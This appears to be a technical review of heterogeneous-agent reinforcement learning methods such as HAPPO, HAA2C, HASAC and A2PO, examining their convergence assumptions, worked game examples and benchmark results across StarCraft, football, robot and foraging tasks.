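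The abstract of the 2023 paper lists HAA2C among new methods that generally outperform their existing counterparts, but the paper's experiments do not include MAA2C, the simultaneous counterpart of HAA2C. Zhong and colleagues also left HAA2C out of their tests on StarCraft, simulated football, robot hands and a humanoid robot with 17 agents. The evidence that HAA2C beats MAA2C therefore comes only from the curves in the 2022 paper, and neither paper includes a MuJoCo test of HAA2C with more than six agents.

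Few later papers test HAA2C. *HCPO* (2025) proposes a hierarchical method and compares it with four others on MuJoCo. On HalfCheetah with two agents, HAA2C came second, and HCPO's final return was about 23% higher. This independently suggests that HAA2C can compete with clipped methods, but the result comes from one task with only three seeds. Most work on sequential updating uses HAPPO as the baseline instead. *B2MAPO* compares its method with MAPPO, HAPPO and A2PO, another sequential method, and the main baselines in *ACPO* (2026) are MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO.

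## What the convergence guarantees cover

The theorems behind HAPPO and HAA2C guarantee that, under an idealised procedure, the joint return never falls and the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium. They do not cover how good that equilibrium is.

### Six assumptions

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | In deep-learning practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The agents' gains add up to the change in a single return | Holds in cooperative benchmarks |
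| Full observability | An agent can change its behaviour in one state and leave the rest alone | Often fails, because agents act on partial observations |
| Exact advantages | Each agent knows what its change is worth | Fails, because a learned critic estimates them from a finite batch |
| Exact maximisation | An agent never does worse than it would by keeping its old policy | Fails, because agents take a few gradient steps |
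| Separate policies | One agent's update leaves the others' policies unchanged | Holds unless agents share a network |
| Random order | Every agent sometimes goes first, so none keeps an unused gain | Holds in the standard versions |

Zhong and colleagues assume full observability because finding the best joint policy for agents that each see only part of the state can take more than exponential time in the worst case. In their experiments, agents act on their current observation or on a recurrent network's memory of past ones.

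If the two-room robot can't observe which room it is in, HAA2C's exact update lowers its return to −9, even with perfect advantages. The exact procedure with the Kullback–Leibler penalty avoids this drop, because its bound holds for any pair of joint policies, including policies that depend only on observations. But without seeing the room, the robot can get a return of at most 0.025, by going forward 5% of the time in both rooms, compared with 1 if it could see the room.

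Estimating advantages causes errors even in a game with one state. In the doorway game, after agent 1 has moved from 0.30 to 0.36, agent 2's true incentive to go is 0.2. If the agents estimate it from 100 plays, the standard error is about 0.3, so the estimate has the wrong sign in roughly a quarter of batches. In those batches, agent 2's update reverses part of agent 1's gain.

The theorems describe how HAPPO and HAA2C would behave with unlimited data and computing power. MAPPO with separate networks lacks these guarantees, because its simultaneous updates can lower the joint return even when every estimate is exact.

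### Equilibrium and optimum

An equilibrium rules out gains by one agent acting alone, but several agents might still gain by changing together. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this can cost with a game that has one state, two agents and three actions:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
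| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −20 | −20 | 20 |

All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Both agents start by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each, which gives an average reward of −8.2. Against such a partner, A earns −5 on average, B −14 and C −12, so both agents shift towards A.

Updating the agents in turn makes this worse. If agent 1 raises its probability of A to 0.72 and lowers the other two to 0.14 each, agent 2's average rewards become −2 for A, −15.8 for B and −14.4 for C, so A's lead over C grows from 7 to 12.4. Liu and colleagues calculate that agents trained with MAPPO or HAPPO end up always choosing A, for a reward of 5 when 20 was available, and their experiment gave the same result.

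Monotonic improvement holds throughout, since the return rises from −8.2 to 5. It also makes the agents' position hard to leave. If both agents move a probability $d$ from A to C, the return becomes

$$5 - 50d + 65d^2$$

which stays below 5 until $d$ exceeds 0.77. Nor is there any general limit on the loss: if two Cs paid 2,000, two As would still be an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would still lose 25.

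The starting policies matter, though. Agents that began by choosing at random would earn on average −11.7 from A, −10 from B and −6.7 from C, so they would shift towards C. Liu and colleagues chose the skewed start to represent agents that find a reasonable solution early and settle on it.

### HASAC's entropy bonus

Their remedy is heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), which rewards agents for staying unpredictable. Its objective adds an entropy bonus to the shared reward at every step:

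$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{H}(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that chooses uniformly at random. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Agents still update in turn, but each agent's best policy now chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected value given the other agents' policies. Actions with lower values are therefore less likely, but every action keeps a nonzero probability.

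With $\alpha = 10$, agent 1 first moves to probabilities of 0.53, 0.21 and 0.26 for A, B and C. Agent 2 responds with 0.44, 0.22 and 0.34. Agent 1 now earns −6.6 on average from C and −9.0 from A, so it starts to favour C, and the two agents then reinforce each other's preference for C. During the first round, the average reward falls from −8.2 to about −9.3. HAPPO's guarantee rules out such a fall, so HAPPO cannot reach C this way.

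Liu and colleagues calculated the final policies for several temperatures. The average rewards in the last column follow from their probabilities.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 2.7 |
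| 20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | −7.3 |

Only one of these temperatures earns the agents more than the poor equilibrium. At 15 they usually choose C, but they mismatch so often that they earn less than they would by always choosing A. In training runs, a temperature of 5 also led the agents to C, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise from learning the critic on stored samples. A suitable temperature depends on the size of the rewards, and HASAC can adjust it automatically during training. Lowering it once the agents favour C would keep them choosing C with fewer mismatches.

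HASAC's theorem doesn't guarantee the best joint policy either. Liu and colleagues prove that reward plus bonus never falls and that the agents converge to a quantal response equilibrium, where no agent can raise that total alone. The outcome at $\alpha = 5$ is such an equilibrium. They also overstate one step of their argument, saying that a round of sequential updates finds the best joint policy for the current values. At $\alpha = 1$ that policy would choose C almost always, but their own calculation takes the agents to A. The improvement result doesn't need this step, because each agent can keep its old policy.

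In the experiments, HASAC scored best on 31 of 35 tasks. On eight StarCraft maps, its median win rate averaged 93%, compared with 88% for MAPPO and 84% for HAPPO. These gaps can't be credited to the entropy bonus alone, because HASAC, unlike the PPO methods, also reuses old data. An ablation on a simulated ant with four agents gives better evidence of the bonus's effect. A version with deterministic policies and fixed exploration noise reached lower returns and varied much more between runs.

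### Does each agent's step help?

HAPPO's guarantee covers a whole round of updates, so one agent's update can still undo part of what earlier agents gained. In *Order Matters*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) propose agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO) to prevent this.

Suppose agent 2 decides whether the team enters a room. Inside, the reward is 1 if agent 1 succeeds and −1 if it fails. Staying outside gives 0. At first agent 2 enters half the time and agent 1 succeeds 40% of the time, so entering is worth −0.2 and the joint return is −0.1. Agent 1 updates first and learns to succeed every time, which raises the return to 0.5. But agent 2 updates using advantages from the old batch, in which entering was worth −0.2, so it learns to stay outside and the return drops to 0. The round still raises the return by 0.1, as the theorem requires, even though agent 2's step lowers it by 0.5.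 Clipping would make such reversals smaller by limiting how much agent 1's policy changes.

HAPPO's correction doesn't help here because it reweights the predecessors' actions only at the step where agent 2 acts, and agent 1 acts later. A2PO also reweights the later steps. With $\delta_t$ as the critic's one-step error and $w_t$ as the product of the predecessors' new-to-old probability ratios at step $t$, it estimates the advantage as

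$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \left(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \lambda \min(1, w_{t+j})\right)\delta_{t+k}$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary generalised advantage estimation. In the room example, with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, agent 1's failures get a weight of 0 and its successes a weight of 1. The estimated value of entering rises from −0.2 to 0.28, and agent 2 enters. The estimate is still below the true value of 1 because the cap prevents the successes from counting for more than they did in the old data.

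A2PO makes three other changes to HAPPO. It clips the predecessors' combined ratio as well as the agent's own, gives agents early in the order a tighter clipping range, and alternates between choosing the next agent at random and choosing the one with the largest average advantage in absolute terms.

Wang and colleagues also derive bounds on the difference between the true and predicted returns. If five agents each change their action probabilities by at most 0.001 in total variation distance, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of size $\xi$, the predicted gain is at most $1.0\,\xi$. The error can be up to $2.0\,\xi$ for MAPPO, $0.66\,\xi$ for HAPPO, and $0.44\,\xi$ plus 100 times the total correction error for A2PO. MAPPO's error bound is always at least twice the largest possible predicted gain, so it can never guarantee an improvement. The bounds for HAPPO and A2PO can if the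 steps are small.

A2PO's bound is the tightest only if its correction errors add up to less than about 0.2% of $\xi$. Its guarantee for each agent's step contains the same kind of error, which the agent can't reduce by changing its policy less. Wang and colleagues argue that this error shrinks as the critic learns. Their objection to HAPPO rests on a similar term, caused by the policy changes of the agents updated before a given agent. That term overstates the danger, because it stays positive even when that agent keeps its policy unchanged and so can't lower the return.

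On nine StarCraft maps, the median win rates averaged 96.9% for A2PO, 88.7% for MAPPO and 81.9% for HAPPO. All three used parameter sharing, which breaks an assumption of HAPPO's theorem. HAPPO trailed MAPPO because of two maps, MMM2 and 3s5z vs 3s6z. On the other seven, HAPPO averaged 92.6% and MAPPO 89.3%.

In simulated five-a-side football with separate networks, A2PO scored 9.0 goals per match, HAPPO 2.7 and MAPPO 2.0. A2PO's agents completed 67% of their passes and HAPPO's 49%.

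Ablations support the explanation based on stale advantages. Adding the correction to HAPPO improved it significantly, though A2PO still performed better, while a comparable correction did not generally improve MAPPO. A2PO also matched or beat a method that collects a fresh batch before every agent's update, which removes the problem but requires more data.

*B2MAPO* accepts the objection to HAPPO but argues that errors in the advantage estimates can still lead A2PO to a poor solution, and that updating one agent at a time is slow. Its method batches the updates of agents that don't depend on each other, and took 60.4% less time to train than A2PO.

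### Sharing a network within a type

Agents of the same type often learn faster from pooled experience, so a natural compromise is to use one network per type. But sharing a network causes baseline drift (identified by Yu et al., 2025), which corrupts HAPPO's ratios.

Suppose agents 1 and 3 share a network and agent 2 has its own. Agent 1 updates first and raises its probability of going through the doorway from 0.30 to 0.36. Agent 2, its partner there, corrects for this change, calculates an incentive to go of 0.2, and also goes more often. Agent 3 then updates on its own experience elsewhere, which changes the shared network and raises agent 1's probability to 0.43. Agent 2's incentive to go is now about −0.16, so its update went in the wrong direction.

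Yu and colleagues tested four versions of HAPPO on StarCraft. When agents shared parameters, either within types or all together, HAPPO found cooperative tactics sooner but then oscillated and failed to reach high win rates. Storing every agent's old policy before the round began helped notably but didn't solve the problem, since it ignores how one agent's update alters the others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, HAPPO with full sharing reached win rates above 87% on seven maps, which suggests that a broken assumption doesn't always spoil learning.

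Yu and colleagues' remedy, optimal marginal deterministic policy gradient (OMDPG), uses no probability ratios. It scores an agent's action by taking the value of the joint action and subtracting the value when a null action replaces that agent's action. Earlier agents' actions stay fixed, and later agents take the actions their current policies favour. The critic must therefore estimate values for joint actions that never occurred in the data, so OMDPG trains several critics and lowers the value estimate where their estimates differ.

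Yu and colleagues say that OMDPG preserves monotonic improvement, but they don't prove that HAPPO's guarantee still holds for it. HAPPO's lemma averages over all the actions that later agents might take, whereas OMDPG uses only the actions those agents favour.

The table gives win rates on four StarCraft maps with mixed unit types.

| Map | OMDPG (%) | HASAC (%) | MAPPO (%) | HAPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
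| MMM2 | 89 | 90 | 93 | 45 |
| 6m2m vs 15m | 87 | 58 | 47 | 39 |
| 8m3m vs 21m | 82 | 80 | 38 | 11 |
| 12m4m vs 30m | 65 | 29 | 2 | 15 |

OMDPG's lead grows on the larger maps, but it differs from HAPPO in its critics, deterministic policies and reuse of old data, so the four-way HAPPO test is better evidence about shared networks. The baselines also vary between studies, with HAPPO winning 89% of its games on MMM2 in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 52% in Wang and colleagues'. OMDPG is also slower, taking 19.6 hours of computing on MMM2 compared with 14.2 for HAPPO.

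### Results for shared rewards

In the table, "exact" means that all six assumptions hold. IPPO and MAPPO have bounds on how much one update can lower the joint return, but they are too loose to guarantee an improvement.

| Property | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | HAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The joint return never falls from one round to the next | No proof; large simultaneous steps can lower it | No proof; large simultaneous steps can lower it | Proved for exact updates | Proved for exact updates |
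| Each agent's own step never lowers the return | No proof | No proof | No; a later agent can undo an earlier gain | No; a later agent can undo an earlier gain |
| The agents end at a Nash equilibrium | No proof | No proof | Proved for exact updates | Proved for exact updates |
| The agents find the best joint policy | No | No | No | No |
| A guarantee of improvement for neural networks trained on sampled data | None | None | None | None |

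## The developers' experiments in cooperative games

HAPPO's guarantees apply to an exact procedure that differs from the algorithm people run, so the evidence for that algorithm comes from experiments. Its developers tested it in two papers. Kuba and colleagues compared HAPPO with IPPO and MAPPO in the 2022 ICLR paper that introduced it. Zhong and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks in their 2023 extension of that paper, but did not include IPPO.

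All of these tests use a shared reward, so a baseline can differ from HAPPO only in the critic's input, network sharing and update order. The table shows which of these differ in the main tests and who ran the baseline.

| Test | Baseline | What differs from HAPPO | Who ran the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2022 | IPPO | Critic input, network sharing, update order | HAPPO's developers |
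| Simulated robots, 2022 and 2023 | MAPPO | Network sharing, update order | HAPPO's developers |
| StarCraft, 2023 | MAPPO | Network sharing, update order | The developers of MAPPO and of SMACv2 |
| Football, 2023 | MAPPO | Network sharing, update order | MAPPO's developers |
| Two robot hands, 2023 | MAPPO | Update order | The benchmark's developers |
| Speaker Listener, 2023 | MAPPO | Update order | HAPPO's developers |

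### HAPPO against IPPO on simulated robots

Kuba and colleagues ran their main comparison on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. They list settings for 12 tasks. The ant tasks have 2, 4 or 8 agents, the half-cheetah and walker tasks each have 2, 3 or 6, the swimmer task has 10, and the two humanoid tasks have 17. The researchers report that HAPPO and HATRPO earned higher returns than IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG in every scenario. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost all tasks, and its lead over the baselines grew with the number of agents.

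The results appear only as learning curves, with no table of scores and no stated number of seeds, so they rank the algorithms but do not reliably measure the differences between them.

The IPPO agents shared one policy network, so all three design choices differ at once. Any of them could explain why IPPO did worse.

IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO used an actor learning rate of 0.000005, whereas Zhong and colleagues later used 0.0005 or 0.001, 100 or 200 times higher. Such a low rate may have held back all three methods. HATRPO has no actor learning rate, and Kuba and colleagues chose its divergence limit separately for each task, which may partly explain why it did better than them.

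Zhong and colleagues also used larger networks and narrower clipping ranges. They report that MAPPO trailed HAPPO by "not very large margins" on their five main robot tasks, four of which were in the 2022 set. IPPO might also have come closer to HAPPO, but the developers did not rerun it. Their only direct evidence that HAPPO beats IPPO is therefore the 2022 curves, from a comparison with three differences and an unusually low learning rate.

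Kuba and colleagues also ran experiments on three StarCraft maps, two hard and one super-hard. HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO all won 100% of their games, and the team concluded that the benchmark was too easy to show a difference between them. In the abstract, they nevertheless claim a significant lead over strong baselines "on all tested tasks".

### StarCraft, where the units are mostly alike

Zhong and colleagues tested again on StarCraft, using ten hard and super-hard maps and five from SMACv2, a newer version with more randomness and more varied units. They trained for 10 million to 40 million steps with at least three seeds. The table gives median win rates in per cent, with the SMACv2 maps last.

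| Map | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m vs 9m | 83.8 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| 25m | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| 5m vs 6m | 77.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| 3s5z | 97.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| 10m vs 11m | 87.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| MMM2 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 66.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| 27m vs 30m | 76.6 | 93.8 | 80.0 | 45.3 |
| corridor | 92.5 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 82.8 |
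| 6h vs 8z | 76.2 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 92.2 |
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 65.6 |
| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 62.5 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 34.4 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 11 | 16.2 | 19.3 | 29.7 | 25.0 |

HAPPO's median is below MAPPO's on 10 of the 15 maps. Averaged over the ten older maps, HAPPO won 84% of its games and MAPPO 88%. On the SMACv2 maps, HAPPO averaged 40% and MAPPO 43%. MAPPO's lead is larger than either method's standard deviation between runs on six maps, and HAPPO's is on only one, Terran.

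Zhong and colleagues describe HAPPO and HATRPO together as comparable or superior to MAPPO and QMIX. That is a reasonable summary for HATRPO, which averaged 89% on the older maps, but HAPPO did slightly worse than MAPPO.

The result is still respectable, because most StarCraft teams consist of similar units, which favours MAPPO's shared network. Zhong and colleagues' main point is that HAPPO stays competitive without a shared network.

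The developers also see evidence of monotonic improvement in the learning curves. On the maps 25m and 27m vs 30m, HAPPO and HATRPO improved steadily while the baselines oscillated. But HAPPO finished below MAPPO on both maps, and the baseline runs came from other teams' code. On 27m vs 30m, HAPPO used a tighter clipping range of 0.05, which may also have smoothed its learning.

### Football and the 17-agent humanoid

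HAPPO did better where agents have different jobs. Zhong and colleagues tested it on five drills from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. In each drill, a few attackers try to score. Each method trained for 25 million steps, or 50 million on the hard counterattack drill, with six seeds. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with standard deviations in brackets.

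| Drill | HAPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 96.9 (1.1) | 94.9 (0.9) | 2.0 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 77.3 (7.4) | 76.8 (3.6) | 0.5 |
| Three against one | 94.7 (3.1) | 88.0 (4.2) | 6.7 |
| Easy counterattack | 92.0 (1.6) | 87.8 (6.4) | 4.2 |
| Hard counterattack | 88.1 (5.8) | 77.4 (11.0) | 10.8 |

QMIX never succeeded more than 16% of the time. HAPPO averaged higher than MAPPO on all five drills, and Zhong and colleagues note that its lead tends to grow with the number of agents and the variety of their roles. The largest lead, on the hard counterattack, is only about twice its standard error because MAPPO's runs varied widely.

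The MAPPO scores came from runs by Yu, Velu and colleagues. IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm in these drills, so the football test is the closest the 2023 paper comes to a comparison with IPPO.

MAPPO's agents shared one network, so HAPPO's lead could come from using separate networks, from updating the agents one at a time, or from both. Fu and colleagues' football results partly support the first explanation, because their separate networks beat a shared one in half the tasks without sequential updates.

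The same problem affects the developers' most striking result. In the humanoid task, 17 agents control dissimilar parts of one body. Over three seeds, HAPPO produced a walking humanoid, while MAPPO failed completely. Both methods used the same code and settings, including the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the difference arises because one shared policy struggles to choose the right action for so many different body parts, and because sequential updates coordinate the agents' learning. The experiment changes both policy sharing and the update scheme at once, so it cannot separate their effects. They explain the smaller gaps on the other robots only by the first reason, saying that one flexible network can learn to control every part of those robots. If so, the size of HAPPO's lead depends on how much sharing hurts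 MAPPO, and the humanoid result is mainly evidence against sharing one network among very different agents.

### Tests that isolate the update order

In two of the 2023 comparisons, MAPPO had separate networks and a centralised critic, so its only design difference from HAPPO was the update order.

Speaker Listener, one of the particle tasks, is the cleaner of the two because Zhong and colleagues ran both methods in their own code with the same settings. But they describe the particle tasks as relatively simple, and say only that HAPPO performed comparably to MAPPO or better across them. Comparing two methods on a task that both can solve shows little about the effect of update order.

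The other comparison uses harder tasks from a benchmark in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Two simulated hands, each with 24 joints, work together on tasks such as catching an object or lifting a pot. Zhong and colleagues chose three tasks and ran three seeds. HAPPO consistently earned higher returns than MAPPO, varied less between runs, and at least matched a single PPO agent. Zhong and colleagues attribute HAPPO's advantage over MAPPO to updating the agents in turn.

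This is the developers' best evidence for that claim, but the two methods differed in more than update order. The MAPPO results came from Chen and colleagues' code. The developers ran HAPPO with 256 parallel simulations, whereas Chen and colleagues report using 2,048. In PPO-type methods, the number of parallel simulations affects how much data each update uses and how often the policy changes, and either could affect the final return.

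The choice of tasks may matter too, since the benchmark has 20 and the 2023 paper used three. In Chen and colleagues' runs, with one agent per hand and ten trials per task, single-agent PPO beat both HAPPO and MAPPO in most cases. They suggest that PPO benefits from seeing all the observations, whereas each hand's policy in HAPPO and MAPPO sees only some. The gap narrowed on most of the harder tasks that need both hands to cooperate. HAPPO's better results against PPO in the 2023 paper could reflect the tasks chosen, a better implementation or different settings.

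Kuba and colleagues ran a related test in 2022, but with HATRPO instead of HAPPO. HATRPO significantly outperformed both IPPO and MAPPO when those methods also used separate networks. In another experiment, on a two-agent and a six-agent robot, a version of HATRPO with one shared network still beat MAPPO. These results show that HATRPO's lead doesn't depend only on separate networks. However, HATRPO also limits each agent's divergence directly instead of clipping, and it wasn't subject to the very low actor learning rate. It beat HAPPO on almost every robot task in that paper, so updating agents in turn, which HAPPO does too, can't fully explain its success.

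HAPPO's separate networks won far more StarCraft games than the simultaneously updated ones that Fu and colleagues tested in a separate study, with win rates of 88.8% against 13% on MMM2 and 77.5% against 44% on 5m vs 6m. Updating in turn may have made separate networks much more effective, but the two teams used different code and settings, and HAPPO's results on MMM2 vary widely between studies.

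### What the ablations remove

Zhong and colleagues also tested two altered versions of HAPPO on the walker, with two agents and with six. In the first version, all the agents shared one network. It settled on worse policies than standard HAPPO, and the gap was larger in the task with more varied agents. This supports using separate networks in HAPPO, but it doesn't measure the effect of sharing in general, because sharing also causes baseline drift in HAPPO. This drift doesn't occur in MAPPO, which doesn't correct for the updates of earlier agents.

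The second version kept separate networks but updated the agents in the same order every round. With two agents, it did worse than standard HAPPO throughout training. With six, it learned faster at first, but standard HAPPO, which randomises the order, finished higher. Zhong and colleagues link this to the convergence theorem, which assumes a random order. Another possible reason is that a fixed order always gives the same agent the noisiest correction.

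Both altered versions still update the agents one after another. Zhong and colleagues did not test HAPPO with simultaneous updates (MAPPO with separate networks) on the humanoid, although their code could already run it, as the Speaker Listener test shows. This would have shown whether 17 separate networks can learn to walk without updating in turn.

Without that control, the developers' results support HAPPO as a whole for teams whose members do different jobs. There is much less evidence that updating agents in turn helps by itself, and it comes mainly from three hand tasks whose baseline came from other code.

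### The cost in computing time

Zhong and colleagues measured the computing time needed to update agents one after another on seven robot tasks. They ran HAPPO and parameter-sharing MAPPO for 1 million steps each, with three seeds, on one desktop with an RTX 3090 Ti graphics card.

HAPPO's updates took roughly twice as long as MAPPO's on six of the seven tasks. On the six-agent walker, for example, they took 25.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 for MAPPO. But updates are a small part of a run, which also includes simulating the robot. The whole run took 409 seconds with HAPPO, about 7% longer than the 383 seconds with MAPPO.

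On the 17-agent humanoid, the update times were almost equal, at 76.7 and 71.3 seconds. MAPPO trains only one network, but on the data of all 17 agents, so its computation also grows with the size of the team. HAPPO's whole run on this task took about 8% less time.

In longer runs of 10 million steps, HAPPO took 8.1% more time than MAPPO on the two-agent half-cheetah and 8.6% more on the six-agent walker. It generally earned higher returns than MAPPO after the same computing time. MAPPO's agents shared a network in these tests, so the extra time reflects both HAPPO's separate networks and its updating of agents in turn.

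HAPPO's relative slowdown can be greater when the simulator is fast, because the updates then take up more of the total time. The hand benchmark runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics card. On three of its four catching tasks, Chen and colleagues measured about 24,000 frames per second with HAPPO and 35,000 with single-agent PPO, or about a third fewer with HAPPO. On the fourth task the difference was 28%. PPO trains one policy for both hands, so the difference also includes the time HAPPO needs for a second network.

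## Retests by other groups in cooperative games

HAPPO's developers reported its clearest gains on football drills and a 17-agent humanoid, where agents have different jobs. Other groups have since run HAPPO and IPPO on tasks the developers did not choose. HAPPO's results on these tasks range from the best of eleven methods to complete failure.

### Foraging, kitchens and warehouses

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on 21 shared-reward tasks. They argue that researchers rely too heavily on StarCraft and football, where much of the skill lies in countering scripted opponents. Many of their tasks require agents to explore together and act at the same moment. In foraging, several agents often have to reach an item together to collect it. Warehouse robots earn a reward only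 when they deliver a shelf, and the two cooks in Overcooked only when they deliver a soup.

The eleven methods included HAPPO, MAPPO and MAA2C, but not IPPO or HAA2C. Papadopoulos and colleagues report using five seeds per method. They trained for 10 million steps in foraging, 40 million in the warehouse and 40 million or 100 million in the kitchens. The table gives average returns.

| Task | HAPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C |
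|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Foraging, 9×9 grid, 3 agents | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Foraging, 11×11 grid, 3 agents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12×12 grid, 2 agents | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Foraging, 20×20 grid, 5 agents | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Foraging, 25×25 grid, 8 agents | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Foraging, 30×30 grid, 7 agents | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
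| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 1.46 | 2.91 | 2.25 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 24.07 | 17.10 | 6.87 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 9.69 | 4.14 | 1.38 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0.00 | 280.00 | 286.80 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 160.10 | 0.30 | 487.80 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

HAPPO scored 0.00 on six of the seven foraging tasks, and MAPPO scored above zero on five of those six. In Cramped Room, HAPPO scored 0 and MAPPO scored 280. HAPPO scored higher than MAPPO in two of the three warehouse tasks, and its 9.69 in the larger warehouse was the best result of all eleven methods.

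HAPPO's win in Asymmetric Advantages is less secure. Its average is 160.1 with a spread of 159.9, exactly what two runs scoring 320 and 0.2 would give, so the win may come from one successful run.

MAPPO led in six of the other eight tasks: three versions of Spread, two tasks where agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates, and, narrowly, one image-based game. HAPPO led in two other image-based games, but both methods performed poorly in those. Across all 21 tasks, MAPPO had the higher average on 15 and HAPPO on five, with one tie.

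### Possible reasons for the zeros

Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that HAPPO does badly where exploration and synchronised action are crucial. Every method except HAPPO shared one policy network among the agents, so HAPPO differed from MAPPO in both network sharing and update order, as in most of the developers' own tests. The experiment therefore can't show which part of HAPPO is responsible.

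In the foraging task with five agents, MAPPO's shared network learned from 50 million agent-steps, while each of HAPPO's five networks learned from 10 million. That difference could determine whether agents learn at all when rewards are rare, but HAPPO did well with four robots in the warehouse, where rewards are also rare. Longer training there may have helped, although HAPPO also trained for 40 million steps in Cramped Room and earned no reward.

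Settings may matter as much as the algorithm. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran HAPPO without retuning, using the configuration its developers suggested for challenging tasks. They ran MAPPO and MAA2C with the defaults of a code library that Papoudakis and colleagues had extended for an earlier benchmark, which already included foraging and warehouse tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but HAPPO can be sensitive to its settings. Its developers' learning rates for simulated robots differ at least a hundredfold between their two papers.

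The results are therefore good evidence that HAPPO doesn't work reliably on new tasks without tuning, but weaker evidence that updating agents in turn or giving them separate networks caused the failures.

HAPPO also took much longer to train. The table gives average hours per task.

| Tasks | HAPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Spread | 9 | 3 | 2 |
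| Overcooked | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Pressure plates | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Image-based games | 337 | 82 | 95 |

In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, HAPPO took 1.5 to 4 times as long to train as MAPPO, whereas its developers, Zhong and colleagues, measured less than 10% extra time on simulated robots. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on CPUs, except for the image-based games, while Zhong and colleagues used a GPU. Grid worlds are also fast to simulate, so HAPPO's slower updates take up a larger share of the total training time.

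### When agents need different policies

Separate networks seem to hurt performance in foraging, but they can be necessary when agents in the same situation must act differently. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *HyperMARL* with two games in which each of $n$ agents picks one of $n$ actions. If $k$ agents pick the same action, each of them earns $1/k$ in the Specialisation game and $1/(n-k+1)$ in the Synchronisation game. An agent therefore earns 1 in Specialisation only if nobody else picks its action, and in Synchronisation only if all the agents pick it.

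In the main version, agents play ten rounds and see the previous round's actions. Tessera and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. The last column of the table shows the payoffs that agents choosing uniformly at random would receive.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared network with agent index | Random choice |
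|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

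Tessera and colleagues conclude that separate networks excel at Specialisation and a shared network at Synchronisation. This conclusion needs some caution, because with 16 agents separate networks only match the random column in both games, so they seem to have learned almost nothing. They still beat the shared network at Specialisation because it does worse than chance, scoring $1/n$, which is what agents earn when they all pick the same action.

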